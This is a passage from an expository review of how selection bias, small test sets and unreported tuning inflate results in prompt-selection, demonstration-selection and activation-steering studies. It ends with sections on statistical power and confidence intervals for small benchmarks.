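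The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of the 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the luckiest of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Five tasks, including one on formal fallacies and one on naming a film from emoji, account for 51 of these 56 failures, and eight tasks had none. With models at normal precision, the share of failures fell to 15.8%, so compressing the models to lower precision explains some of the failures but not most.

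Some of the 56 prompts that failed to beat the luckiest guesser may still have been better than chance. The baseline assumes that the guessers' errors are independent, but 200 prompts for one model tend to get the same items right. This overlap lowers the expected maximum, so the baseline is somewhat too high.

Yauney and Mimno checked the baseline against held-out data. They randomly split each task's items 100 times, using 75% to choose the best of 200 prompts and 25% to test it. The chosen prompt beat chance on the test items 73% of the time overall, 81% of the time when its selection score had beaten ordinary chance, and 92% of the time when that score had beaten the luckiest guesser. But the stricter baseline also rejected about a fifth of the prompts that went on to beat chance, compared with 2% for the ordinary one. Its predictions were correct slightly less often overall (79% against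 82%), so it suits researchers who would rather miss a good prompt than accept a bad one.

The test sets in this check had at most 50 items, which makes "above chance" a weak standard. Random guessing scores above 50% on about 44% of two-option tests with 50 items. On the formal fallacies task, the best of 200 prompts scored above 50% on 37% of the splits.

Published results held up better when Yauney and Mimno recalculated the baseline for two earlier studies that had reported their best prompts and how many they tried. One, by Mizrahi and colleagues, compared paraphrased instructions. The other, by Sclar and colleagues, compared formats, such as spacing and separators, on tasks with 1,000 items.

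| Results | Prompts tried | Experiments | Beat ordinary chance | Beat the luckiest guesser | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yauney and Mimno, 4-bit models | up to 200 | 288 | 255 | 199 | 22.0% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 165 | 152 | 147 | 3.3% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 117 | 116 | 109 | 6.0% |
| Sclar and colleagues | 320 | 53 | 51 | 46 | 9.8% |

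The 22% figure therefore applies to weak models on small, hard tasks after a long search. Fewer results from stronger models fail the test because those models score further above chance. But a result can pass and still be several points too high, since the baseline is only used to check whether a score could come from guessing.

It is hard to know how often papers report an uncorrected maximum. Yauney and Mimno read a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from EMNLP 2023, a large conference on language processing. Six reported using more than one prompt. Three of the papers said they reported the highest score, and only one of those three said how many times it had used the validation set.

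### When labelled data are available

Tuning a prompt on labelled examples is legitimate when they are available, as they usually are to a company that wants to sort customer messages and either has some labelled ones or can pay for them. Perez and colleagues ask researchers to count every labelled example they used, whether it shaped the prompt, the decoding or any other part of the method. They also ask researchers to list all the prompts they considered and report the number of test evaluations, ideally one.

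*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (2022) describes a framework for building systems from language models and search engines. One of its procedures takes 100 labelled examples, draws several sets of five demonstrations, scores each set on the other 95 examples, and keeps the best. The method therefore uses all 100 examples, even though the prompt contains only five. The chosen set's score is the highest of several, so an unbiased estimate of its performance requires questions that were not used to choose it.

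Perez and colleagues argue that a tuned prompt should be compared with ordinary supervised training on the same total number of labels, including those used for tuning. In 2021 that meant retraining a model, because GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at once. Some models now accept more than a million tokens, so a researcher with 100 labelled examples can often put all of them in the prompt, instead of including five and using the other 95 to select them.

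### Do selected demonstrations beat random ones?

Many newer methods choose demonstrations by a rule instead of comparing whole prompts by their scores. The most common rule is to retrieve the labelled examples whose embedding vectors are closest to that of the question. This rule doesn't use the test answers, so choosing demonstrations with it causes no winner's curse, although tuning the rule on the test set still would. It does need a pool of labelled examples much larger than the prompt, so it doesn't count as true few-shot learning.

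*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites two 2024 papers for the view that the choice of demonstrations is "the most critical factor" in how well in-context learning works. Papers that introduce a selection method tend to report that it outperforms the alternatives. *DICE* (2025), which scores demonstrations for language-model agents, finds that higher-scoring ones lead to more correct answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and beat random ones. *RIDE* (2025), which ranks demonstrations meant to make a model's replies more helpful and safe, reports that its 20 top-ranked candidates helped more than 20 random ones.

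Selecting examples by similarity has done less well in tests by researchers who were not proposing the method themselves. For school mathematics problems, *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) found that similar worked solutions were not reliably better than random ones, and in some settings were considerably worse. The paper suggests that similar solutions may distract the model more than random ones do.

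*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) reports a more surprising failure. Schoch and Ji ran Llama 2 13B on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, with many orders and numbers of demonstrations, and recorded the average accuracy associated with each example. They then built prompts from the six examples with the highest averages. Accuracy varied less with these prompts than with random demonstrations, but it was lower when the prompt had more than one demonstration. Luck in the first stage could explain a lack of improvement over random examples, but not a drop in accuracy. One model and one dataset are not enough to conclude that selecting examples this way generally lowers accuracy.

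*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a robotics study, provides the clearest held-out comparison so far. Its robot control model reads demonstrations of a task before attempting it. The study compared demonstrations similar to the current task, random ones, and ones that had measurably raised the robot's success rate in earlier trials, testing all three on new episodes. Over 19 tasks, selection by measured usefulness beat selection by similarity by 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.2). Selection by similarity beat random selection by 0.1 points (interval −4.2 to 4.5). This result is consistent with a modest benefit from similarity, but not with one as large as the benefit of measured usefulness.

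The choice of demonstrations clearly mattered here, since the pool with the lowest measured usefulness scored more than 20 points below the best pool. The size of the advantage from selecting demonstrations by usefulness rather than similarity is uncertain. On the seven tasks of the main experiment, it was 7.8 points with one evaluation seed and 11.8 with another, even though the demonstrations were the same. Selecting by usefulness also requires trial runs, which selecting by similarity does not. The experiments used robots, and whether the result carries over to language tasks is an open question.

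A good comparison of selection strategies also needs several sets of demonstrations per strategy, because one lucky set can make a strategy look good. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark on extracting information from noisy documents, tested four strategies based on document complexity and drew five sets of three demonstrations for each. The researchers fixed all 20 sets before the main run and changed none after seeing results. Readers can therefore compare the difference between strategies with the spread among sets within each strategy.

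### Longer prompts

The advantage of careful selection shrinks as prompts get longer. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared four selection methods with random selection on 18 datasets and three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The methods favoured examples that were similar to the question, different from one another, ordered from easy to hard, or all hard. Of the 216 comparisons, 18 showed a statistically significant gain over random selection. Chance alone would produce about 11 if the tests were one-sided, or about 5 if they were two-sided.

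Thirteen of the 18 gains were in classification, which made up only 60 of the comparisons, so selection probably does help on some classification tasks. The study ran each translation and summarisation setup only three times and could easily have missed small gains, which makes the other results weaker evidence against selection. But the gains can't have been large on average. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the best selection method for each dataset raised the average score only from 0.574 to 0.586, and choosing the method with the highest score each time inflates even that gain.

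Selecting examples by similarity did help when the prompt held few examples. According to the study, selection adds little to larger prompts because 64 random examples already span more than 80% of the full dataset's range, as measured by the volume their embeddings enclose.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, agree that selection matters less in long prompts but find that it still helps. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 demonstrations, 20 of them similar to the question and the rest random. This mixture consistently beat a fully random prompt, and it matched or beat the strongest alternative with much less computation. On TREC, the question-sorting task, selecting by similarity alone brought almost no improvement after the first 50 demonstrations, while random selection kept improving up to 200. On the other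 three datasets, random selection came close to similarity-based selection within 200 demonstrations.

These methods chose from pools of up to 100,000 labelled examples. One variant also grouped the test questions into clusters and picked demonstrations to match them. It used no test answers, but a user who receives questions one at a time could not cluster them at the start. Golchin and colleagues suggest updating the clusters as questions arrive.

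Adding more demonstrations can lower accuracy. In the 2024 study, accuracy generally began to fall once the examples filled more than a quarter of the model's context window. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results for random demonstrations on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen2.5-7B scored far above the other models with 4 demonstrations and below all of them with 128, so the ranking of the models depended heavily on the number of demonstrations.

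## How do steering studies choose the layer and strength, and how much hangs on the choice?

Some steering studies choose the layer and strength using items set aside for that purpose, others use the test items, and a few do not state which data they used.

### Which data chose the setting

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer for contrastive activation addition using their test questions, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* used a separate validation split. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer for task vectors using a development set.

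*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which rescales at most 100 individual numbers inside a model instead of adding a vector to a whole activation. The researcher has to choose how many numbers to rescale and how strongly. Feng and colleagues describe a full sweep for each task as the usual practice, and cite as examples contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers selected attention heads. A full sweep can use either validation or test questions, and their description doesn't make clear which were used to choose the settings.

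*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) tested a new way of computing task vectors against four older ones. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested and compared three published methods on up to 36 models.

| Study and method | Data that chose the setting | Settings tried | Test items |
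|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, contrastive activation addition | The test questions (for the layer) | Every layer, at strengths −1 and +1 | 50 per behaviour |
| Hendel and colleagues, task vectors | A development set of unstated size | A range of layers | Probably 50 per task |
| Feng and colleagues, AUSteer, main results | Not stated | Both choices from 1 to 100; number of combinations not stated | 200 to 3,270, depending on the task |
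| Feng and colleagues, AUSteer, quick search | 100 validation examples | Not stated | As above |
| Kwon and colleagues, three older methods | 32 labelled examples | A range of layers | Probably 500 per task |
| Kwon and colleagues, their own method | Not stated | A grid of values for one parameter | Probably 500 per task |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | The test word pairs | 2,048 on a 32-layer model | 50 per task |
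| Da Silva and colleagues, task vectors | The test word pairs | Every layer | The default in Hendel and colleagues' code |

"Probably" marks sizes inferred from the published scores. Nearly all of Hendel and colleagues' task-vector accuracies are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 items. Kwon and colleagues' unsteered accuracies are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which fits 500 items.

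Choosing the layer on the test questions does not necessarily bias the result much. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, steering raised the corrigibility score from 0.64 to 0.91, and it worked at a cluster of neighbouring layers. If four layers were nearly tied and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the formula for selection bias gives about 0.03, which is small compared with the rise of 0.27. The same bias would matter much more for the behaviours on which steering had little effect.

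### When the paper does not name the data

When researchers don't say which data they used to choose their settings, that isn't evidence that they used the test set. For AUSteer, a second experiment limits how much the choice of data could have mattered. Feng and colleagues repeated their search on Llama 2 7B with only 100 validation examples. Average accuracy over five reasoning and mathematics tasks was 61.0%, compared with 61.3% after the full sweep and 56.0% without steering. SADI, the strongest older method in the comparison, reached 59.5%.

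If the full sweep used validation data, its score has no selection bias. If it used the test questions, the 0.3-point gap between it and the quick search includes both any luck in the full sweep and the real loss from choosing with fewer examples, so luck probably added little. The gap is a noisy estimate, since each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and it comes from one model. But nothing in the quick search suggests that AUSteer's advantage depends on how the researchers ran the sweep.

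The choice of which component to steer is less visible but made a larger difference. One version of AUSteer rescales numbers in the attention heads, and another rescales numbers in the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. On Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward version averaged 61.3% and the attention version 59.6%, about the same as SADI. On Qwen3-8B, the attention version did better, with 83.2% against 81.5%. Feng and colleagues report both versions. Quoting only the better one for each model would add a choice between two results to the sweep already done within each version.

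The same paper also gives a small example of how much picking the best result can matter. In a preliminary experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Feng and colleagues steered individual entries in the 128-entry output of one attention head in Llama 2 7B. They tried every fourth entry, one at a time. The best of these 32 entries raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while SADI, which steered the whole head, reached 73.7%. The experiment probably used the full test set of 3,270 questions, because the unsteered accuracy is identical to the one they report for that set.

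With 3,270 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points. The best of 32 equally good entries would score about 1.6 points too high if their errors were independent, and about 0.6 points too high if any two entries gave different results on 5% of the questions. Luck cannot explain the four-point gain over the unsteered model, but it could explain most or all of the 0.8-point lead over SADI. This does not affect AUSteer's main results, because the full method instead chooses entries whose values are consistently higher, or consistently lower, when the model reads a correct answer than when it reads an incorrect one.

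### Choosing on 32 examples

Choosing the layer on a small selection set leaves the test score unbiased, but the chosen layer may be a poor one, which makes the method look worse than it could. Choosing on the test set instead makes the method look better than it is.

Kwon and colleagues used 32 labelled examples to choose the layer, or the number of layers, for task vectors, function vectors and a related method called state vectors. At 70% accuracy, a score on 32 examples has a standard error of 8.1 points. Suppose a model has 32 layers whose true accuracies have a spread of 5 points, and the errors in any two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for real gain given earlier, the best layer would be about 10 points better than the average layer, and a layer chosen on 32 examples would be about 8 points better. A layer chosen on 500 examples would be almost as good as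 the best one.

In this example, the older methods would score about 2 points less than they would at their best layer. Kwon and colleagues' method, Linear Task Vector, beat the best older method by 9.2 points on Llama 2 13B and by 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over eight classification tasks. A noisy choice of layer could explain part of those margins but probably not all. The older methods would lose more if only a few layers worked well and selection on 32 examples often failed to pick one of them.

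Linear Task Vector doesn't require choosing a layer, because it changes only the final activation. It uses 256 unlabelled questions to learn a linear map from the activation without demonstrations to the change that demonstrations would cause. The researcher still has to set a parameter that keeps the map's coefficients small, and Kwon and colleagues chose a value of 5 by grid search on data they do not name. But average accuracy was 75.2% whether they set it to 1, 5 or 10, so the choice of data makes no practical difference.

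### A search on 36 models

Function vectors and task vectors both came from studies of a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether they work more widely, using 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were finding antonyms, putting verbs into the past tense, naming capitals, and translating single words between English and four other languages. They tested each method on nine of these tasks, using German only for function vectors and Italian only for task vectors. They tested task vectors on just 29 of the models because software changes had broken the original code for the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families.

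For each model and task, they built a function vector from prompts with ten demonstrations and added it while the model processed a prompt with none. They then recorded accuracy on 50 word pairs. They repeated this for every combination of

- eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64
- eight numbers of attention heads, from 2 to 1,024
- every layer of the model

A model with 32 layers has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings, and one with 80 layers has 5,120. Some models have fewer than 1,024 heads, so their grids are slightly smaller. Task vectors have no strength or number of heads to choose, so Da Silva and colleagues searched only over layers.

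They compared each result with the accuracy of the same model when it had five demonstrations in its prompt:

peak recovery = highest accuracy at any setting / accuracy with five demonstrations

The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which peak recovery passed each threshold.

| Method | 50% of five-demonstration accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
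| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the full search, function vectors reached less than half of the five-demonstration accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs. The comparison slightly favours function vectors because they were built from ten demonstrations, which usually work a little better than five.

### Why these results look worse than the original ones

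The 35% for task vectors can be consistent with Hendel and colleagues' finding that task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, because an average can be high while many individual tasks fall short. In their results for LLaMA 13B, task vectors kept 91% of ordinary accuracy on average over 18 tasks but reached 90% on only ten of them.

Their results also include some clear failures. On Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, task vectors reached 26% accuracy in translating from English to Spanish, compared with 76% for ordinary in-context learning. For English to French, the figures were 28% and 60%. Da Silva and colleagues later found that function vectors also performed poorly at translating from English in many models.

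The choice of models accounts for more of the difference. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on every task in GPT-J, which Hendel and colleagues had also used. The vectors also worked in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but they failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Most of the 36 models have fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the overall shares mainly reflect small models and would probably be higher for a collection of large ones.

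The results also depended on whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-trained models than in the corresponding base models, while task vectors usually worked as well or worse.

Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why models differ so much. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, attention types and other architectural features, and found no pattern. The models also differ in their training data, which the study could not control.

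All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Kwon and colleagues provide some evidence from a 2025 model, Qwen3-8B, on eight classification tasks. The model's accuracy averaged 69.7% without demonstrations and 85.8% with about 30. Function vectors raised the average to 71.3% and task vectors to 75.5%, which is about 10% and 36% of the possible gain. Choosing the layer did not bias these scores, because Kwon and colleagues chose it using the 32 labelled examples. The recovery ratio is misleading on these tasks, because Qwen3-8B reaches 81% of its accuracy with demonstrations even when unsteered, so a vector with no effect would pass the 75% threshold. The ratio is less misleading for word-pair tasks, where most models get few answers right without demonstrations.

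### What a maximum does to a negative result

*Steering off Course* does not describe a separate selection set for function vectors or task vectors in its main text or appendix. Its formula for peak recovery takes the maximum over settings on the same prompts used to compute the reported accuracy. This would be a serious weakness in a paper that claimed success.

Here, the bias strengthens the main finding. Da Silva and colleagues argue that the methods often fail, even though their procedure favors the methods. If they had scored the winning settings on new word pairs, average accuracy would probably have been lower, and fewer pairs would have reached the 90% threshold. The 48% of pairs in which function vectors fell short is therefore more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. Because of the same bias, a reader could not cite the table as evidence that function vectors work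 in 52% of cases.

The methods could still be better than these results suggest. A model might respond to a setting outside the grid, such as different strengths at several layers. The accuracy with five demonstrations is also an estimate, and where it was too high, the vector was compared against too high a standard. Neither possibility seems likely to explain failures as large as those in the first column of the table.

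The rise from 20% to 52% is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the benefit of tuning or the full search's many more chances to produce a lucky score. The default results also cover several settings. They use a strength of 1 with two possible numbers of heads, and they appear to take the best layer, which makes 64 settings on a 32-layer model.

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the rise is due to chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with five demonstrations, so the 90% threshold is 72% accuracy. Near that level, the standard error on 50 items is about 6.5 points. Suppose also that four of the default settings are nearly tied for best, that 64 are nearly tied in the full search, and that the settings' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Selection bias then inflates the best score by about 3 points for the default settings and 7 for the full search, so the full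 search adds about 4 points by chance.

At default settings, 17% of the model-task pairs had a recovery between 75% and 90%, equivalent to an accuracy between 60% and 72% in this example. If these pairs are evenly spread over that range, an extra 4 points would lift about a third of them over the threshold, and chance would account for 5 or 6 of the 32 percentage points. With independent errors, it would account for about 12. Most of the rise is probably real under either assumption, but the calculation depends on a guess about how many settings are nearly tied. Scoring the winning settings on another 50 word pairs would measure chance's share of the rise directly.

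The pattern within the grid also suggests that the benefit is real. When Mistral 7B (version 0.3) was naming capitals, the function vector had little effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. Accuracy then kept rising up to 512 heads, whereas a lucky score would more likely appear as an isolated peak. On the same task, GPT-J nearly reached its maximum accuracy with only 2 of its 448 heads. The default of 2 or 16 heads therefore suits GPT-J, the model on which Todd and colleagues developed the method, but is far too few for Mistral.

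### A scoring error in DoLa

The third method in *Steering off Course* is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". It changes a model's output by comparing two layers instead of adding a vector. Applying the model's final output step to an intermediate activation gives a set of next-token probabilities for that layer. DoLa picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and gives each token the score

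score = log (probability at the final layer / probability at the earlier layer)

DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises in those layers is more likely to be correct. It discards tokens whose probability is less than α times that of the most likely token. The user sets α and the group of layers from which DoLa can pick an earlier layer to compare with the final one.

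These scores become log-probabilities only after the softmax rescales them so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. According to Da Silva and colleagues, the original evaluation skipped this step and summed the raw scores over each answer's tokens. The raw scores were positive, so longer answers received higher totals. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correct answer to some questions is also the longest, and the error favoured DoLa on those questions.

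Da Silva and colleagues recomputed the results for Llama 7B with the softmax included. MC1 is the share of questions on which the correct answer scores highest. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to correct answers, and MC3 measures how often correct answers score above incorrect ones.

| Measure on TruthfulQA | Without DoLa | DoLa as first reported | DoLa recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
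| MC2 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MC3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The correction halves the gain on MC2 and reduces the gain on MC3 by about a third. To confirm that length was responsible, Da Silva and colleagues made all the raw token scores of the model without DoLa positive and added 20 to each, a change whose only effect is to favour long answers. This raised MC2 for Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.62, almost as large a gain as was first reported for DoLa.

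The MC1 gain remains after the correction, but it depends on α. At the original study's value of 0.1, with the best of four groups of layers, the corrected MC1 for Llama 7B is 0.255, slightly below the 0.257 without DoLa. The score of 0.32 requires α = 0, which Da Silva and colleagues found by trying six values and keeping the one with the highest MC1 on the same questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error is about 1.6 points, and a gain of 6 points is too large to be luck, even as the best of nine settings.

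For most other models, DoLa did not help even at its best setting. On Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, all three TruthfulQA measures stayed within a point of their original values. Qwen 2 72B got worse on all three, with MC2 falling from 0.63 to 0.46. Pythia 6.9B was the only other model with a clear improvement on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy on FACTOR, a second factuality test, fell from 51% to 48%. Llama 7B improved on FACTOR from 58% to 63%, and the correction did not reduce that gain.

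At α = 0.1, the corrected MC1 was lower with DoLa than without it for eight of the ten models. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.37 to 0.28. Reporting only the best setting hides these losses, because a search that includes a nearly harmless setting will usually select it. A few of the smaller differences are also uncertain because the main results and the appendix disagree. For Qwen 2 7B, MC1 falls from 0.39 to 0.37 in the main results but rises from 0.355 to 0.373 in the appendix.

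Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the method fails because its premise is wrong for most models. When they tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing against an earlier layer therefore reveals little about which answer is true.

### How stable is the best layer?

If the best layer were stable across models, researchers could find it once and reuse it, without further sweeps or the selection bias they add. Hendel and colleagues found some evidence of this stability. Their task vectors worked best at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, even though these have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Performance varied with layer in a similar way in GPT-J and Pythia.

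Da Silva and colleagues found much less agreement for function vectors. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. The two results are partly compatible, because Hendel and colleagues averaged accuracy over 18 tasks before looking for the peak. Averaging can produce a smooth curve with one maximum even if individual tasks peak at different layers. Da Silva and colleagues also covered many more model families.

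Some of the variation in the later study is probably noise. Suppose one layer is truly 2 points better than another, and the two give different results on 10% of items. On a 50-item test, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the worse layer scores higher about a third of the time. With dozens of layers, several of them nearly tied, the top-scoring layer can easily change from one set of items to the next. A map of best layers based on 50 word pairs will therefore look more disorderly than the true pattern.

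If the best layer moves only among nearly equal ones, a researcher loses little by reusing an old value. Feng and colleagues found this kind of plateau for AUSteer's two settings, the strength and the number of rescaled entries. On COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points across strengths from 20 to 50 and entry counts from 64 to 100. Yet across their tasks and models, the best strength ranged from 8 to 100 and the best number of entries from 2 to 100. Some of that range must come from near-ties, although Feng and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the task.

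Task vectors can work poorly at the wrong layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that recovery was often high at the best layer but low on average over all layers. The low average shows that a layer cannot be picked at random, but it overstates the risk for someone who starts from a sensible guess, because it includes layers where nobody would expect the method to work.

A setting tuned on one prompt template may also be partly specific to that template, since Todd and colleagues' function vectors were much less accurate with other templates. A researcher who moves to a new model, task or prompt format therefore needs at least a few labelled examples to check the old layer, or a rule that picks a new layer without a full sweep.

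## What can a small benchmark show, and how should its uncertainty be stated?

Even when researchers fix every setting in advance, a small test may not show which of two methods is better. Many gaps in the studies above are between 1 and 5 percentage points, and many test sets have 50 to 500 items. Whether a test of that size can detect such a gap depends largely on how often the two methods' results differ on the same item.

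### The smallest gap a test can detect

Suppose two methods answer the same n items. On each item, the difference between their scores is +1 if only method A is right, −1 if only method B is right, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on a share d of the items and their accuracies differ by g, this difference has variance d − g². Therefore

standard error of the difference = √((d − g²)/n) ≈ √(d/n)

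With 20% disagreement and 50 items, the standard error is 6.3 points.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a real difference of a given size significant. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all measured gaps fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50%. Raising it to 80%, the customary minimum, requires a true gap that is another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

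smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(d/n)

The table shows this gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items | Items needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same items, 10% disagreement | None | 6.3 | 2.8 | 310 |
| Same items, 20% disagreement | 17.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 620 |
| Same items, 40% disagreement | 25.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1,250 |
| Different items, both methods near 70% | 25.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 1,300 per method |

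The first cell is empty because two methods that disagree on 10% of items can't differ by more than 10 points. On 50 items, they would disagree on about five, and even if one method were right on all five, a split that lopsided would occur by chance 6% of the time. With ten disagreements, the split must be at least 9–1 to be significant. Detecting a one-point gap when the methods disagree on 20% of items would take about 15,700 items.

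The last row shows why Miller recommends paired comparisons. If two methods have the same accuracy p and their item scores have a correlation ρ, they disagree on a share 2p(1−p)(1−ρ) of the items. At 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 21% of the items. Testing them on different items has the same effect as raising that disagreement to 42%, so pairing halves the number of items needed in this example. Readers cannot calculate the disagreement from the two accuracies alone, so Miller asks researchers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

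When a model samples its answers at random, researchers can also reduce the sampling noise by averaging several answers to each question. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that averaging ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Scoring the probability of the correct answer, as Panickssery and colleagues did, removes the sampling noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since that can change the score itself and make it depend more on which questions the test contains.

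### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A test with low power misses most real improvements and overestimates the size of those it finds. If two methods disagree on 20% of 50 items, the measured gap between them has to exceed 12.4 points to be significant. When the true gap is 5 points, a significant result occurs about one time in eight. These significant results show an average gap of about 15 points, three times the true value, and about one in 40 of them shows the worse method ahead.

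In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) measured how common low statistical power was in language research. In their example, a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one and disagrees with it on 10% of items. A test with 500 items has a power of about 25%, and significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

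They then examined GLUE, a suite of language tasks for comparing models. For each task, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that the test set could detect with 80% power. On three of the tasks, the average improvement that papers claimed was much smaller than this.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
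| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

Most of the papers did not report a significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that about half of the claimed gains would have passed one, and that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. These figures are rough because, for most comparisons, they had to predict how often the models disagreed.

Researchers can also state a steering experiment's detection limit, the smallest effect it can detect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model rate 67 behaviours on a scale of 1 to 4. Their detection limit for side effects was 0.10 to 0.12 points, and the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. They treat all non-significant side effects as zero, although some could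 be real but near or below the detection limit.

### Four intervals for 35 correct answers out of 50

Suppose a method gets 35 of 50 items right, so its measured accuracy p is 70%. Researchers can calculate a 95% interval around p in several ways.

The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 6.5 points, so the normal interval described at the start runs from 57.3% to 82.7%.

The Wilson interval uses the same bell curve but a different standard error. The normal interval calculates the standard error at the measured accuracy, whereas the Wilson interval tries each possible true accuracy θ and calculates the standard error there. It keeps every θ for which

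|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1−θ)/n)

Solving this for θ gives, with z = 1.96,

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 35 correct answers out of 50, the centre is 68.6% and the half-width is 12.3 points, so the interval runs from 56.2% to 80.9%. Adding two right and two wrong answers to the data would give roughly the same centre. This pulls the interval towards 50% and keeps it from extending past 0% or 100%.

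The bootstrap simulates new tests from the results of the old one. The researcher draws 50 results at random from the 50 observed, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the sample's accuracy. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these accuracies form the interval. Here the upper end is 82%, and the lower end is 56% or 58%, depending on the random draws.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the researcher's beliefs about the accuracy before seeing data. A uniform prior treats all values from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 35 right and 15 wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(36, 16), where each parameter is one more than the corresponding count. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves 56.2% to 80.9%, the same as the Wilson interval to a tenth of a point. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability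 of lying in this range. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the approach to graded answers by replacing the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its counterpart for several categories.

For a score of 35 out of 50, the choice of interval method moves either end by less than two percentage points. The choice matters much more for a perfect 50 out of 50, where the normal and bootstrap intervals both run from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval starts at 92.9% and the Bayesian interval at 93.0%.

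### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to test 95% intervals computed by the normal, bootstrap, Wilson and Bayesian methods. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 artificial test results at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap's rate was also below 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

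The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

The normal interval is most misleading for methods that almost always or almost never work, which an average over all accuracies does not show. On 50 items, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of 93.5% when the true accuracy is 70%, slightly below the nominal 95%. When the true accuracy is 98%, coverage drops to 64%, because more than a third of tests produce a perfect score and an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval covers the true value 96% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

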